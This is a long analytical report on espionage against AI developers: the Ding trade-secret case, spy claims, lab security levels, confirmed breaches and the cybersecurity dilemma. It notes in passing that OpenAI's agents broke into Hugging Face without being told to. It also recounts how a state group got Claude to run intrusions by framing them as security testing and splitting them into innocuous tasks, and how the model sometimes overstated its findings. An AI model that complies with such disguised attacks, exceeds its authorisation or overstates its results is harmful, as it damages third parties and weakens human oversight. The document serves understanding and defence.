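On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. In their commentary *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, practising lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) conclude that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent. Ding's own lawyer had suggested at a June hearing that the government could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences" to the jury about the download.

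That might have saved the charges, but it wouldn't have made Ding a Chinese agent. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding intended to give secrets to anyone in the government. He wrote that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". A startup founder who steals secrets in order to sell to ministries could satisfy section 1831, but few people would call him a spy.

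The government has had trouble with section 1831 in other cases. A judge acquitted a Chinese chipmaker of economic espionage in 2024, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). In July 2026, the Justice Department permanently dropped a 15-year-old case against the Chinese company Pangang, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. But the government won a related case against Walter Liew, who was sentenced to 15 years in 2014 for economic espionage.

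### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), while his lawyers wanted three months of home confinement. Mint, citing the broadcaster KQED, reports that the judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". He also ordered two years of supervised release and restitution of more than $189,000. KQED put the fine at $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500.

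The prison term is in line with those for other commercial thefts. Levandowski got 18 months and Kim got eight. By contrast, Chenguang Gong, who took more than 3,600 files from a company developing military sensors, got 46 months, according to the Justice Department. He got that longer sentence without an espionage conviction, after pleading guilty to a single count of trade-secret theft.

The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his theft convictions. Because a jury had already found him guilty of economic espionage, a higher court could restore that verdict without a second trial.

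On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2023 law it had first applied in February 2026 against a Russian national and two companies, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The department said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, "significant theft of trade secrets", an accusation that does not depend on the overturned espionage counts.

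The sanctions probably matter more to MiraclePlus than to Zhisuan, which Ding's lawyers describe as defunct. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). The indictment says that Ding signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital. Both accounts could be true if the money never arrived, but neither settles whether it did. China's commerce ministry said that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets and threatened unspecified "necessary measures". The theft has become a dispute between the two governments, although no court has attributed it to the Chinese state.

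### What a government could have learned from the files

If Chinese officials had read everything Ding took, they would have learned a lot about how Google builds its AI computers. This could have helped Chinese engineers build their own and might have improved estimates of how much work Google could get out of its chips. But the trade secrets described in the indictment would have revealed little about what a government assessing a rival most wants to know, such as what Google's unreleased models could do or when it planned to train the next one.

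Nothing in the evidence also suggests that any government asked for the files. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the documents to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. He did let MiraclePlus see the video that, according to prosecutors, showed Google's technology, but as part of a sales pitch.

The case is better evidence of how easily an insider can remove information. Google logged file transfers, restricted access to sensitive documents and limited the network access of staff travelling in China. It still took more than a year and a half to discover the main theft, and did so only after Ding had advertised his connection with Google from a stage in Beijing. A trained agent would have drawn much less attention. Public cases probably overrepresent careless thieves relative to competent spies, so Ding's amateurism is weak evidence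 of what a state could do.

### The claim that spies are inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026, Jacob Coxon said on a podcast that China already had spies at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying the South China Morning Post. When the host asked how sure he was, he said 90%. Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and had left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the spying claim irresponsible.

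In the reported remarks, Coxon named no one and described no incident. A pretraining researcher would know how easily a colleague could copy files, but a company wouldn't normally tell him about a counter-intelligence investigation. He was also arguing that an American lead is worth little because China can catch up by stealing, and the allegation supports that argument. Triolo objects that such a claim can do harm, which doesn't show that it is false. Confirming the allegation would take evidence like that in the Xu case, where investigators identified an intelligence officer and what he had asked for.

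Even if Coxon is right, any particular employee could still be very unlikely to be a spy. As an invented example, suppose the two companies employ 5,000 people and each employee has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of secretly working for China. There would be about a 92% chance that at least one employee is a spy, but any given employee would be 99.95% likely to be innocent.

Coxon also claims that China can take American advances whenever it likes. That would require much more than one spy employed somewhere at a lab. The spy must have access to the right files and a way to get them out unnoticed. A source who works in recruitment or on an older product may have neither.

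### Recruitment in China

The United States also recruits human sources, and in May 2025 the CIA published videos in Mandarin inviting Chinese officials to contact it. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, advises the agency's officers on what to ask about AI. Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the research organisation RAND, says little about actual operations. The subjects he lists as useful include the performance of frontier models, their security, sources of training data, evasion of export controls and incidents in which developers lose control of an AI system. Information on these subjects is much closer to what a government would want from an inspector than Ding's files are.

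Mulligan worries that officers may hear something valuable but not recognise it because of the jargon. He therefore wants all officers to have basic AI training and headquarters to supply technical expertise when they need it. This might help prevent another surprise like DeepSeek.

Mulligan also thinks AI researchers may have unusual reasons to cooperate. Money, ideology, blackmail and vanity still work, but some researchers are troubled by what they are building. He suggests telling them that only the United States can ensure AI is developed carefully. A Chinese researcher who has read about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face may be hard to convince. Chinese intelligence officers could appeal to the same worry among American staff who think their employers are moving too fast.

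AI makes human sources less reliable by helping dishonest ones fabricate secrets. Mulligan points out that a source can give a language model the names, structure and past work of an organisation and get back plausible secrets to sell, with forged documents to support them. If fabrication increased the false-alarm rate of the spy in the earlier calculation from 30% to 50%, a report of a breakthrough would raise the government's estimate from 20% to only about 29%, instead of 40%.

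Meeting a source is also becoming harder, particularly in China. Software can search camera footage for an officer's movements long afterwards and flag a passer-by who might have taken something from the officer. Mulligan recommends stricter technique and more officers who do not pose as diplomats. He still expects human intelligence to grow in importance, because forged material will make tested sources more valuable and AI may make electronic communication less secure. Both points are reasonable, but more valuable sources will not necessarily be easier for the CIA to run.

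China has strong defences against such recruitment. According to former American officials, it broke up much of the CIA's network there between 2010 and 2012 and killed or imprisoned more than a dozen sources. In 2023 it widened its counter-espionage law to cover any documents or data related to national security. The reported advice to leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States may also make recruitment harder, since foreign trips give intelligence officers a good opportunity to meet them.

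### The cost of suspicion by nationality

American AI laboratories depend heavily on researchers from China, who would come under suspicion in a spy scare. According to figures from the think tank MacroPolo, cited by Antena 3, these researchers made up 38% of top AI specialists working in the United States, up from 27% three years earlier. Americans made up 37%.

Suppose the 38% figure also applied to the 5,000 employees in the example above, and that every spy came from that group. About 1,900 employees would be from China, and on average two or three of them would be spies. A company that dismissed or sidelined all 1,900 would treat more than 700 innocent people as suspects for each spy it removed. It would also miss any spy from elsewhere. Ames was American, and so was Harold Nicholson, a CIA instructor who sold the names of the agency's trainees to Moscow.

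The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, shows the risk of broad suspicion. The Wire China describes its cases against academics of Chinese origin as mostly failures. In one case, prosecutors accused Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher in Tennessee, of defrauding NASA by hiding his links to a Chinese university. A judge acquitted him in September 2021, finding no evidence that he had intended to deceive the agency, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative* (Thomas, 2021) reports that the ruling echoed wider criticism that many of the initiative's cases were ill-founded.

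The same concern arose in Ding's case, although the evidence of theft was strong. In April 2025, Chhabria said he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent (Eslinger 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*).

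Suspicion meant to protect expertise can also drive experts to a rival. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist trained in the United States, was suspected of communist sympathies in the 1950s and left for China, where he helped develop the country's first satellite and intercontinental missile. One of Ding's employees compared their situation to Qian's in a chat message, and Ding asked to change the subject.

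Controls on what employees do with files avoid much of this harm because they apply to everyone. Google could have looked into the first 129 uploads without knowing where Ding was born. In December 2023, it could also have searched his earlier activity before accepting his word that he had deleted everything. If more than 160,000 people could open many of the documents, as his lawyers claimed, limiting access to those who needed them would have made theft harder for a spy of any nationality.

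## Cyber intrusion into AI developers

An intruder in an AI laboratory's network can collect much of what a human source could, without persuading an employee to take the risk. The public record of such intrusions contains a few confirmed breaches and many reports of attempts, but almost nothing that links the American or Chinese government to a particular theft from a frontier laboratory.

### What an intruder could learn

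A government would probably learn more from email and internal messages than from anything else on a laboratory's network. Managers use them to discuss when the next training run should start, whether the last one was disappointing and how many chips they can get. Research plans and budgets contain figures on the same subjects. Evaluation results show what an unreleased model can do and which safety tests it failed. A government that could read all of these would have much of the information it would want from an inspector.

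Source code is more useful to a rival developer than to a rival government because it shows how a laboratory trains its models but gives little indication of when it will train the next one. With a model's weights, a thief can run the model and test it extensively to find out what it can do. The weights don't show what the developer plans next or whether an army is using the model.

A laboratory can keep its weights on a few closely guarded systems, but most of its staff need email to do their jobs. A government that only wants to follow a rival's progress can therefore target staff email, which is easier to breach. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, while her department was restricting chip sales to China.

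A government may be able to learn about a rival's AI plans without breaking into a laboratory. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* describes a group aligned with China that has tried since at least April 2025 to steal the passwords of AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms. Some of these specialists know what the laboratories and the US government are planning, though they don't hold model weights.

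### RAND's security levels

The usual standard for judging a laboratory's defences is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also defines five security levels (SLs), each based on the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

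| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
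| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The last two rows differ mainly in how much a state wants the model weights. A laboratory at SL4 could expect to withstand a routine operation by Chinese or American intelligence, but might still lose its weights if either government made stealing them a priority. In 2024 the RAND team thought that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

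The most recent assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, dates from about mid-2026 and puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which would mean they can probably keep out criminals but not a determined state. This rating is one author's judgement and does not rest on a published audit. The paper also notes that Anthropic has adopted at least one SL4 measure, allowing computers to run only approved programs. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, agrees that current best practice falls short of SL5 and expects developers to automate much of their AI research before they reach it. Both works focus on American companies.

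The levels describe how well a laboratory protects its weights, so they may overstate how well it protects everything else. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to the ideas behind a model and lists 44 ways to obtain them. Unlike weights, these ideas are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. RAND concludes that they are harder to protect than weights, and the same is presumably true of a training schedule.

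### Confirmed breaches

In the best-known breach of an AI developer, in early 2023, a hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where staff discussed their latest work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times report, says the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees in April 2023 but not the public. They thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI, according to Fortune (2024). Even if they were right about the hacker, an intelligence service with the same access would have found the same discussions and understood better how to use them.

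In April 2026, an unauthorised group of users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model then available only to selected organisations, through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that this happened on the day the restricted release began. Using a model gives far less than possessing its weights, but a few days of use might be enough for a government that wants to know what a rival's unreleased model can do. In March, Anthropic had also accidentally revealed information about the model through a badly configured publishing system, and later that month it exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. A foreign government could have learned from either mistake without breaking in.

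The clearest case of state hackers breaking into a company that builds AI is Russia's intrusion into Microsoft, which develops its own models and has long supplied OpenAI with computing power. Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that Russian foreign intelligence had read the email of some of its senior leaders, and later said that the hackers had also reached some source code. According to Microsoft, they were at first looking for what the company knew about them, so this wasn't an operation against its AI work. But it shows that a state could read executives' email at one of the world's largest technology companies for weeks before anyone noticed.

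There is no confirmed public case of an intruder copying a frontier model's weights. The known leaks of weights from major developers came from people trusted with a copy. Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on a public forum in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral said a customer's employee had leaked an older model.

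### Threat reports

Threat reports describe what security companies see on their own systems and their clients' networks. The companies usually withhold the victims' names and much of the evidence, so outsiders have to trust them. The reports are still better evidence than general warnings because they describe particular operations.

The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said Google had not seen state-linked groups attack frontier models directly, although it often saw attempts at distillation. Google's 8 September report described a wider range of hackers targeting AI research and models. One was UNC6508, Google's name for a Chinese state group that sought proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military research institutions in North America, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat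 Actors, Google Warns* (2026).

This is the strongest public evidence of a Chinese state campaign to steal AI research by hacking, but the institutions described are not frontier laboratories. Extortionists carried out the thefts in the report that most resemble the loss of a commercial model, and they threatened to publish what they had taken unless the victims paid. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how a company that generates media with AI lost code and prompts, and how a healthcare organisation lost a proprietary model. Google has a commercial interest in security and is itself a likely target, but neither gives it an obvious reason to invent the attack on the healthcare organisation.

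In October 2024, OpenAI reported that SweetSpecter, a group it believed to be based in China, had sent OpenAI employees emails carrying malicious software. OpenAI said its defences had stopped the emails from reaching corporate inboxes. The case is good evidence that someone in China wanted access to OpenAI, but it does not show whether other attempts went undetected.

Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) relays a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that five groups linked to China were targeting AI and technology firms around the world, but cautions that nobody has independently verified it. The finding is also hard to assess because "AI and technology firms" is such a broad category. A break-in at a software supplier would count, even if the intruder never looked for anything to do with AI.

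### Testimony and unsupported claims

On 21 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the September 2001 attacks. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials urged the intelligence agencies to do more to protect AI companies. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the focus on terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said counter-intelligence now has to cover many more private companies.

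None of the former officials identified a breach at an AI laboratory, at least in Defense One's account. They may know of classified cases, so their agreement is some evidence, but they described only a motive and a weakness. In separate testimony to the same committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith argued that no private company can match the capabilities and intelligence of a hostile state, and he wanted the government to share classified warnings with the laboratories. The only theft from an AI company that he described in any detail was Linwei Ding's, and he cited the economic espionage verdict that the judge overturned in August.

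Some claims go well beyond this evidence. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, says that insiders reportedly believe hostile states regularly steal frontier model weights. The claim rests on what unnamed employees suspect, with no date, model or laboratory to check. Mahmood also writes that a jury convicted Ding of collaborating with Chinese intelligence officers, although the trial produced no evidence of that. That error is a reason to be more careful with the brief's other claims. Jacob Coxon's claim about spies at OpenAI and Anthropic also has no evidence behind it so far.

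### American operations and Chinese accusations

The best-documented intrusion by the US or Chinese government into the other country's technology companies is the National Security Agency's (NSA) break-in at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken into Huawei's headquarters network. The agency obtained source code and employees' email, including messages from the company's founder, Ren Zhengfei. It wanted to know whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military, and to learn enough about Huawei's equipment to spy on the countries that bought it. According to an NSA document cited by Der Spiegel, the agency had so much data that it did not know what to do with it.

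The NSA said that it did not give stolen secrets to American companies. Even if that is true, its operation against Huawei shows how espionage can overlap with preparation for later intrusions. Huawei now designs AI chips and trains its own models, but in 2014 it mainly made network equipment and phones.

Snowden had also told the South China Morning Post in June 2013 that the NSA had broken into Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tsinghua researchers later founded Zhipu, now one of China's leading AI developers. That link makes the university an obvious place to look for information about Chinese AI today, but it is not evidence of what the NSA wanted in 2013.

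China has become much more willing to publicly accuse the United States of hacking. In January 2025 its national computer emergency centre, CNCERT, published reports blaming American intelligence for intrusions at two unnamed organisations, a research institute that designs advanced materials and a large smart energy and digital information company. In April CNCERT blamed American intelligence for another intrusion, at a supplier of commercial cryptography. The same month, police in Harbin named three alleged NSA officers and accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games' systems and taking part in attacks on Huawei. In October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the phones of employees at the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time, and then into the center itself.

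None of these accusations involves the theft of secrets about AI models. The closest case is DeepSeek, which restricted new registrations in January 2025 after what it called large-scale malicious attacks. Chinese state media, citing a domestic security company, said the attacks had come from internet addresses in the United States, but an attacker anywhere can rent an American server. The reports mainly described attempts to overload DeepSeek's service and guess passwords, and did not show that anyone got in. Days later the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with chat histories and secret keys inside. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it, but it is unknown whether an intelligence service had found it first.

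There is no public evidence that the United States has broken into a Chinese AI developer to study its models, but someone has probably tried. The AI Action Plan directs the intelligence agencies to gather intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, and the Huawei operation shows that the NSA has been able and willing to enter a major Chinese company's network.

### How investigators identify an intruder

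Investigators compare the traces an intruder left, such as malicious software, the servers that controlled it and records of what the intruder opened, with those from earlier cases. If two intrusions used the same unusual code and the same rented server, one group probably carried out both. Google gives a cluster of linked intrusions a label beginning with UNC, for "uncategorised", until it knows enough to treat the cluster as an established group.

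Connecting a group to a government is harder. The choice of victims can help identify a government's involvement, because few criminals want a ministry's correspondence about trade talks. Working hours and language settings provide a little more evidence. CNCERT argued in January 2025 that the intruders kept to American office hours and stopped on American holidays. American companies have used similar reasoning about Chinese groups for years. But a careful intruder can fake such clues. Russian hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics planted traces in their software that pointed to North Korea.

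The strongest attributions use evidence from outside the victim's network. Dutch intelligence reportedly got into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and used a security camera to watch people come and go. Leaks can also provide such evidence. In 2022 the Chinese research group Pangu Lab attributed spying software it had found in 2013 to hackers widely linked to the NSA, because a key in a later leak of the hackers' tools unlocked the software. Governments rarely publish evidence of this kind because of the disclosure dilemma, so it is difficult for outsiders to tell a true accusation from one made for political effect.

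Because of the same secrecy, a lack of reported intrusions is weak evidence that none occurred. An intruder who only reads files causes no damage that would alert the owner, and a victim who notices may not disclose it. The OpenAI breach became public more than a year after the company told its staff, and only because two people spoke to a newspaper. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that China requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and that the United States also has no comprehensive federal rule on public disclosure.

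In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a foreign state has read a particular laboratory's email. If the public would hear about such an intrusion only 20% of the time, the absence of any report should lower the estimate to about 44%. If the public would hear 90% of the time, it should lower the estimate to about 9%. The 20% figure seems closer to the truth for email. The absence of reports is stronger evidence against some uses of stolen weights, because outsiders might recognise a copied model if a company released it, though they would not have that chance if a state only studied the copy in secret.

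### AI agents and the cost of intrusion

For most of this history, the number of skilled people a state had was the main limit on how many networks it could enter and how much of the stolen data it could read. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are loosening both limits.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The operators got Claude to carry out the attacks by presenting them as legitimate security testing and dividing them into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for only four to six important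 decisions in each operation. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

If people really did only 10–20% of the work, and labour were the only constraint, the same team could have run five to ten times as many operations. The true gain was probably smaller because people had to check Claude's results. It sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Critics complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other investigators confirm its account. China rejected the accusation. Anthropic named no victims, so the report does not show that any of the technology companies was an AI developer.

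Later reports suggest that such methods have spread. Anthropic (2026) says that AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations in its September threat report, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. One operation, which Anthropic describes as Russian espionage, automatically rebuilt its tools whenever security software detected them. The same month, Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) covered a case reported by Google in which an apparently criminal attacker planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours. Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets, and named the cost of the best models and computing power as a major barrier. By 16 November, the headline of a new Google Threat Intelligence Group report was that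 attacks by agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Cimpanu (2026), in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*, describes another large campaign that took passwords and keys from organisations including Harvard University and the investment firm SoftBank.

These campaigns favour breadth, which is different from breaking into one well-defended laboratory. Agents may help more after a break-in. The NSA complained of having too much Huawei data, but this would be less of a problem today because a model can search millions of stolen messages for any mention of a training run. That makes email more valuable to a government that wants to follow a rival's progress. Agents also help defenders by searching a laboratory's own records for signs of an intruder, and it is too early to say which side gains more.

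Agents also complicate attribution. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. An agent can work at any hour and write new tools for each victim, which removes some of the habits that investigators use to identify attackers. An agent may also break in without being told to, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, so the trail may lead to a company that never intended an attack. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 partly because the group used a model that Anthropic runs and can monitor. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no usage records with a developer.

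## The cybersecurity dilemma, premise by premise

A government that has worked out who broke into a network still has to work out why. The intruder may only want to read files, or may be preparing to damage the network in a crisis. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan (2017) argues that governments often cannot tell which, and that fear of the worse explanation can push two states towards a conflict neither wants. Buchanan is the political scientist and former White House adviser who testified to the House Intelligence Committee in July. His argument extends a much older one about armies and navies.

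### The security dilemma

John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) for the problem that one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. He thought it arises wherever groups live side by side with no authority above them, even if none of them is aggressive.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates the problem with the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid any country's coast and cut off its trade. British leaders mostly noticed the threat to themselves. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow Germany to conquer Britain, whereas "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis thinks Grey was partly right, since Germany did build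 its navy for use against Britain, but that the British overlooked how easily they could seize German colonies and trade.

The dilemma isn't always this severe. Jervis argues that its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack. Fortresses, for example, are useful only for defence, but tanks can be used for both.

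| | Defence is easier | Attack is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | States can often protect themselves without frightening each other much | The worst case: striking first pays, and nobody can show that they don't intend to |
| Preparations look different | The safest case | A peaceful state can show what it is by buying only defensive weapons, but an aggressor may still attack |

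Vulnerability also matters, because a state that could survive a surprise attack can wait for clear evidence before it reacts. After the Napoleonic Wars, the sea protected Britain, so it could ignore minor trouble on the Continent, while Austria had strong neighbours and thought it had to respond to all of it.

Buchanan thinks hacking belongs in the worst case. His argument has four main premises:

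1. A state that wants the option of attacking a network later has to break into it in advance.
2. A state that only wants to defend its own networks also gains by breaking into other states' networks.
3. Any intrusion into an important network threatens the network's owner.
4. The usual remedies for the security dilemma work poorly in cyberspace.

If all four premises are true, states will keep breaking into each other's networks, and the victims will have good reason to worry even when the intruder means no harm.

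### Premise 1: an attack needs an early start

Buchanan points out that a state usually has to study a target from inside before it can write code that does serious, targeted damage, whereas it can build a missile at home and choose a target later. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell*, a reader's summary of the book, lists the stages of an operation. The attackers pick a target, develop their tools, get authorisation, enter the network and set up a way to communicate with their software. They then move to the machines that matter, trigger the attack and check that it worked. A state that waits for a crisis before starting will probably have nothing ready in time.

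Stuxnet, the best-known example, was a malicious program built to damage centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Researchers discovered it in 2010. It searched for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers, changed the speed of the centrifuges and showed the plant's operators normal readings. The New York Times reported in 2012 that American and Israeli programmers had first planted a program that mapped the plant's controllers and sent the results home, then tested the attack on centrifuges of the same type. An Iranian engineer who found the mapping program would have seen it only collecting information, even though it was the first step in an act of sabotage.

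Nitro Zeus was a much broader American plan for use against Iran if nuclear diplomacy failed. According to *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, Kello's (2017) review of Buchanan's book, American hackers searched Iran's strategic systems for unknown software flaws. They targeted the Fordo nuclear facility and also got into financial, transport and air defence systems. Most public knowledge of the plan comes from journalists who interviewed people involved. The journalists reported that the United States shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear agreement. If Iran had discovered one of these footholds, it could have mistaken preparations for a possible attack for a sign that one was coming.

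The strongest objection to this premise is that footholds don't last. Rebecca Slayton, who reviewed Buchanan's book in *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), thinks he makes it sound too easy to stay inside a network and strike at leisure. Intruders struggle to keep contact with systems that have no internet connection. The longer they wait, the more likely someone is to find them, and the owner may replace the vulnerable software at any time without knowing they are there.

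But the risk of losing access may make states intrude more. Suppose a foothold has a 10% chance of being lost every three months. It then has about a 66% chance of lasting one year and a 43% chance of lasting two. A state that wants to be able to strike in two years can't rely on one foothold, but with three independent ones it has about an 81% chance of keeping at least one. Slayton is right that early access is less useful than Buchanan suggests, but a state that wants it anyway has to break in more often and in more places, which gives its rival more intrusions to find.

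### Premise 2: defenders break in too

The best evidence that states hack for defensive reasons comes from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Buchanan describes how the NSA dealt with a group of Chinese hackers it called BYZANTINE CANDOR. The agency's network defenders asked its hacking unit for help. That unit broke into the machines the group used to relay its operations, and then into five computers the group used to launch them. It found the source code of the group's new tools and information about its future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials.

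The NSA could use such information to recognise an attack before it arrived. Its automated defences could block the incoming traffic, slow it down or let the attackers think they had succeeded. According to NSA documents, the system stopped an attempted attack on four senior military leaders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The attempt was part of the same broad Chinese campaign.

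Kello explains that defenders can't get this information from a safe distance. A spy satellite can photograph troops gathering at a border, but not a hacking tool. A government may likewise break into a rival's AI laboratory defensively, because it fears what it might find there.

Slayton objects that most intrusions have little to do with protecting networks. The United States and Israel attacked Natanz to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, and China steals industrial secrets mainly for economic gain. This is a serious problem for the larger argument, because states in a security dilemma frighten each other without meaning to, and the victim of a truly hostile intrusion is right to be alarmed.

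States could also spend the money on protecting their own systems. According to *The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell*, Buchanan answers that no state can afford to monitor every network and fix every flaw, so watching a few likely attackers is cheaper. But he also says that most successful intrusions exploit known flaws that the owner could have fixed. States could therefore improve their own security considerably before they needed to look inside anyone else's network.

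Buchanan also considers the objection that only a few very capable states could do what the NSA did. He replies that other states may need such intrusions more, because the United States and its partners can collect a great deal just by watching internet traffic. Canada's signals intelligence agency alone had more than 200 sensors around the world. This is a good reason to think weaker states would want to break in, but it doesn't show that they can. The BYZANTINE CANDOR case shows that defensive hacking exists and can be useful, but the share of all hacking that is defensive is unknown.

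### Premise 3: any intrusion can threaten

Buchanan's third premise is that someone who has entered a network for information can often use the same access to damage it, or to reach other networks connected to it. He points to attackers who wiped computers at Sony, the oil company Saudi Aramco and the casino company Sands. None of these attacks needed more access than a purely defensive intrusion would.

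An administrator has to be able to open files on any machine to back them up or repair them, and the same account can usually install programs, change settings and delete data. An intruder who steals an administrator's password to copy documents can therefore also destroy them, and the owner may see only copying until that happens.

The 2015 blackout in Ukraine shows how an intrusion that looks like spying can turn into an attack. Hackers spent months in the office networks of Ukrainian electricity companies, collecting employees' passwords, some of which also let them connect to the systems that controlled the power grid. In December they used those connections to open circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Spies collect passwords too, so an investigator who had found the hackers in November might reasonably have taken them for spies.

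Spying and sabotage can still differ in ways that an investigator may be able to see.

| | An intruder who wants to read | An intruder who wants to do damage |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Programs that search for files, copy them and send them out | Programs that erase ordinary computers, or code written for a particular machine |
| Target | Places that hold secrets, such as email and document stores | Places that control something, such as pumps, power switches or backups |
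| Permissions | Permission to view data is enough | Needs permission to change data, send commands or run programs |

Some of these clues are better than others. Destructive code is strong evidence of sabotage, but its absence is weak evidence of spying because an intruder can bring it in at the last minute. Some intruders bring hardly any tools and use the administrative programs already on the network, a method known as "living off the land". Having only a read-only account suggests spying, but an administrator's account is a much weaker clue because both a spy and a saboteur would want one. The target is often the best clue, since a mailbox full of trade correspondence is useful mainly to a spy and a water pump's controller mainly to a saboteur.

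The premise is therefore too strong if it means that every foothold threatens everything the network's owner cares about. The attack on Saudi Aramco destroyed data across the company's office network, but it didn't stop oil production, because the company had isolated its industrial control systems. A network's owner has to work out what each intruder could reach.

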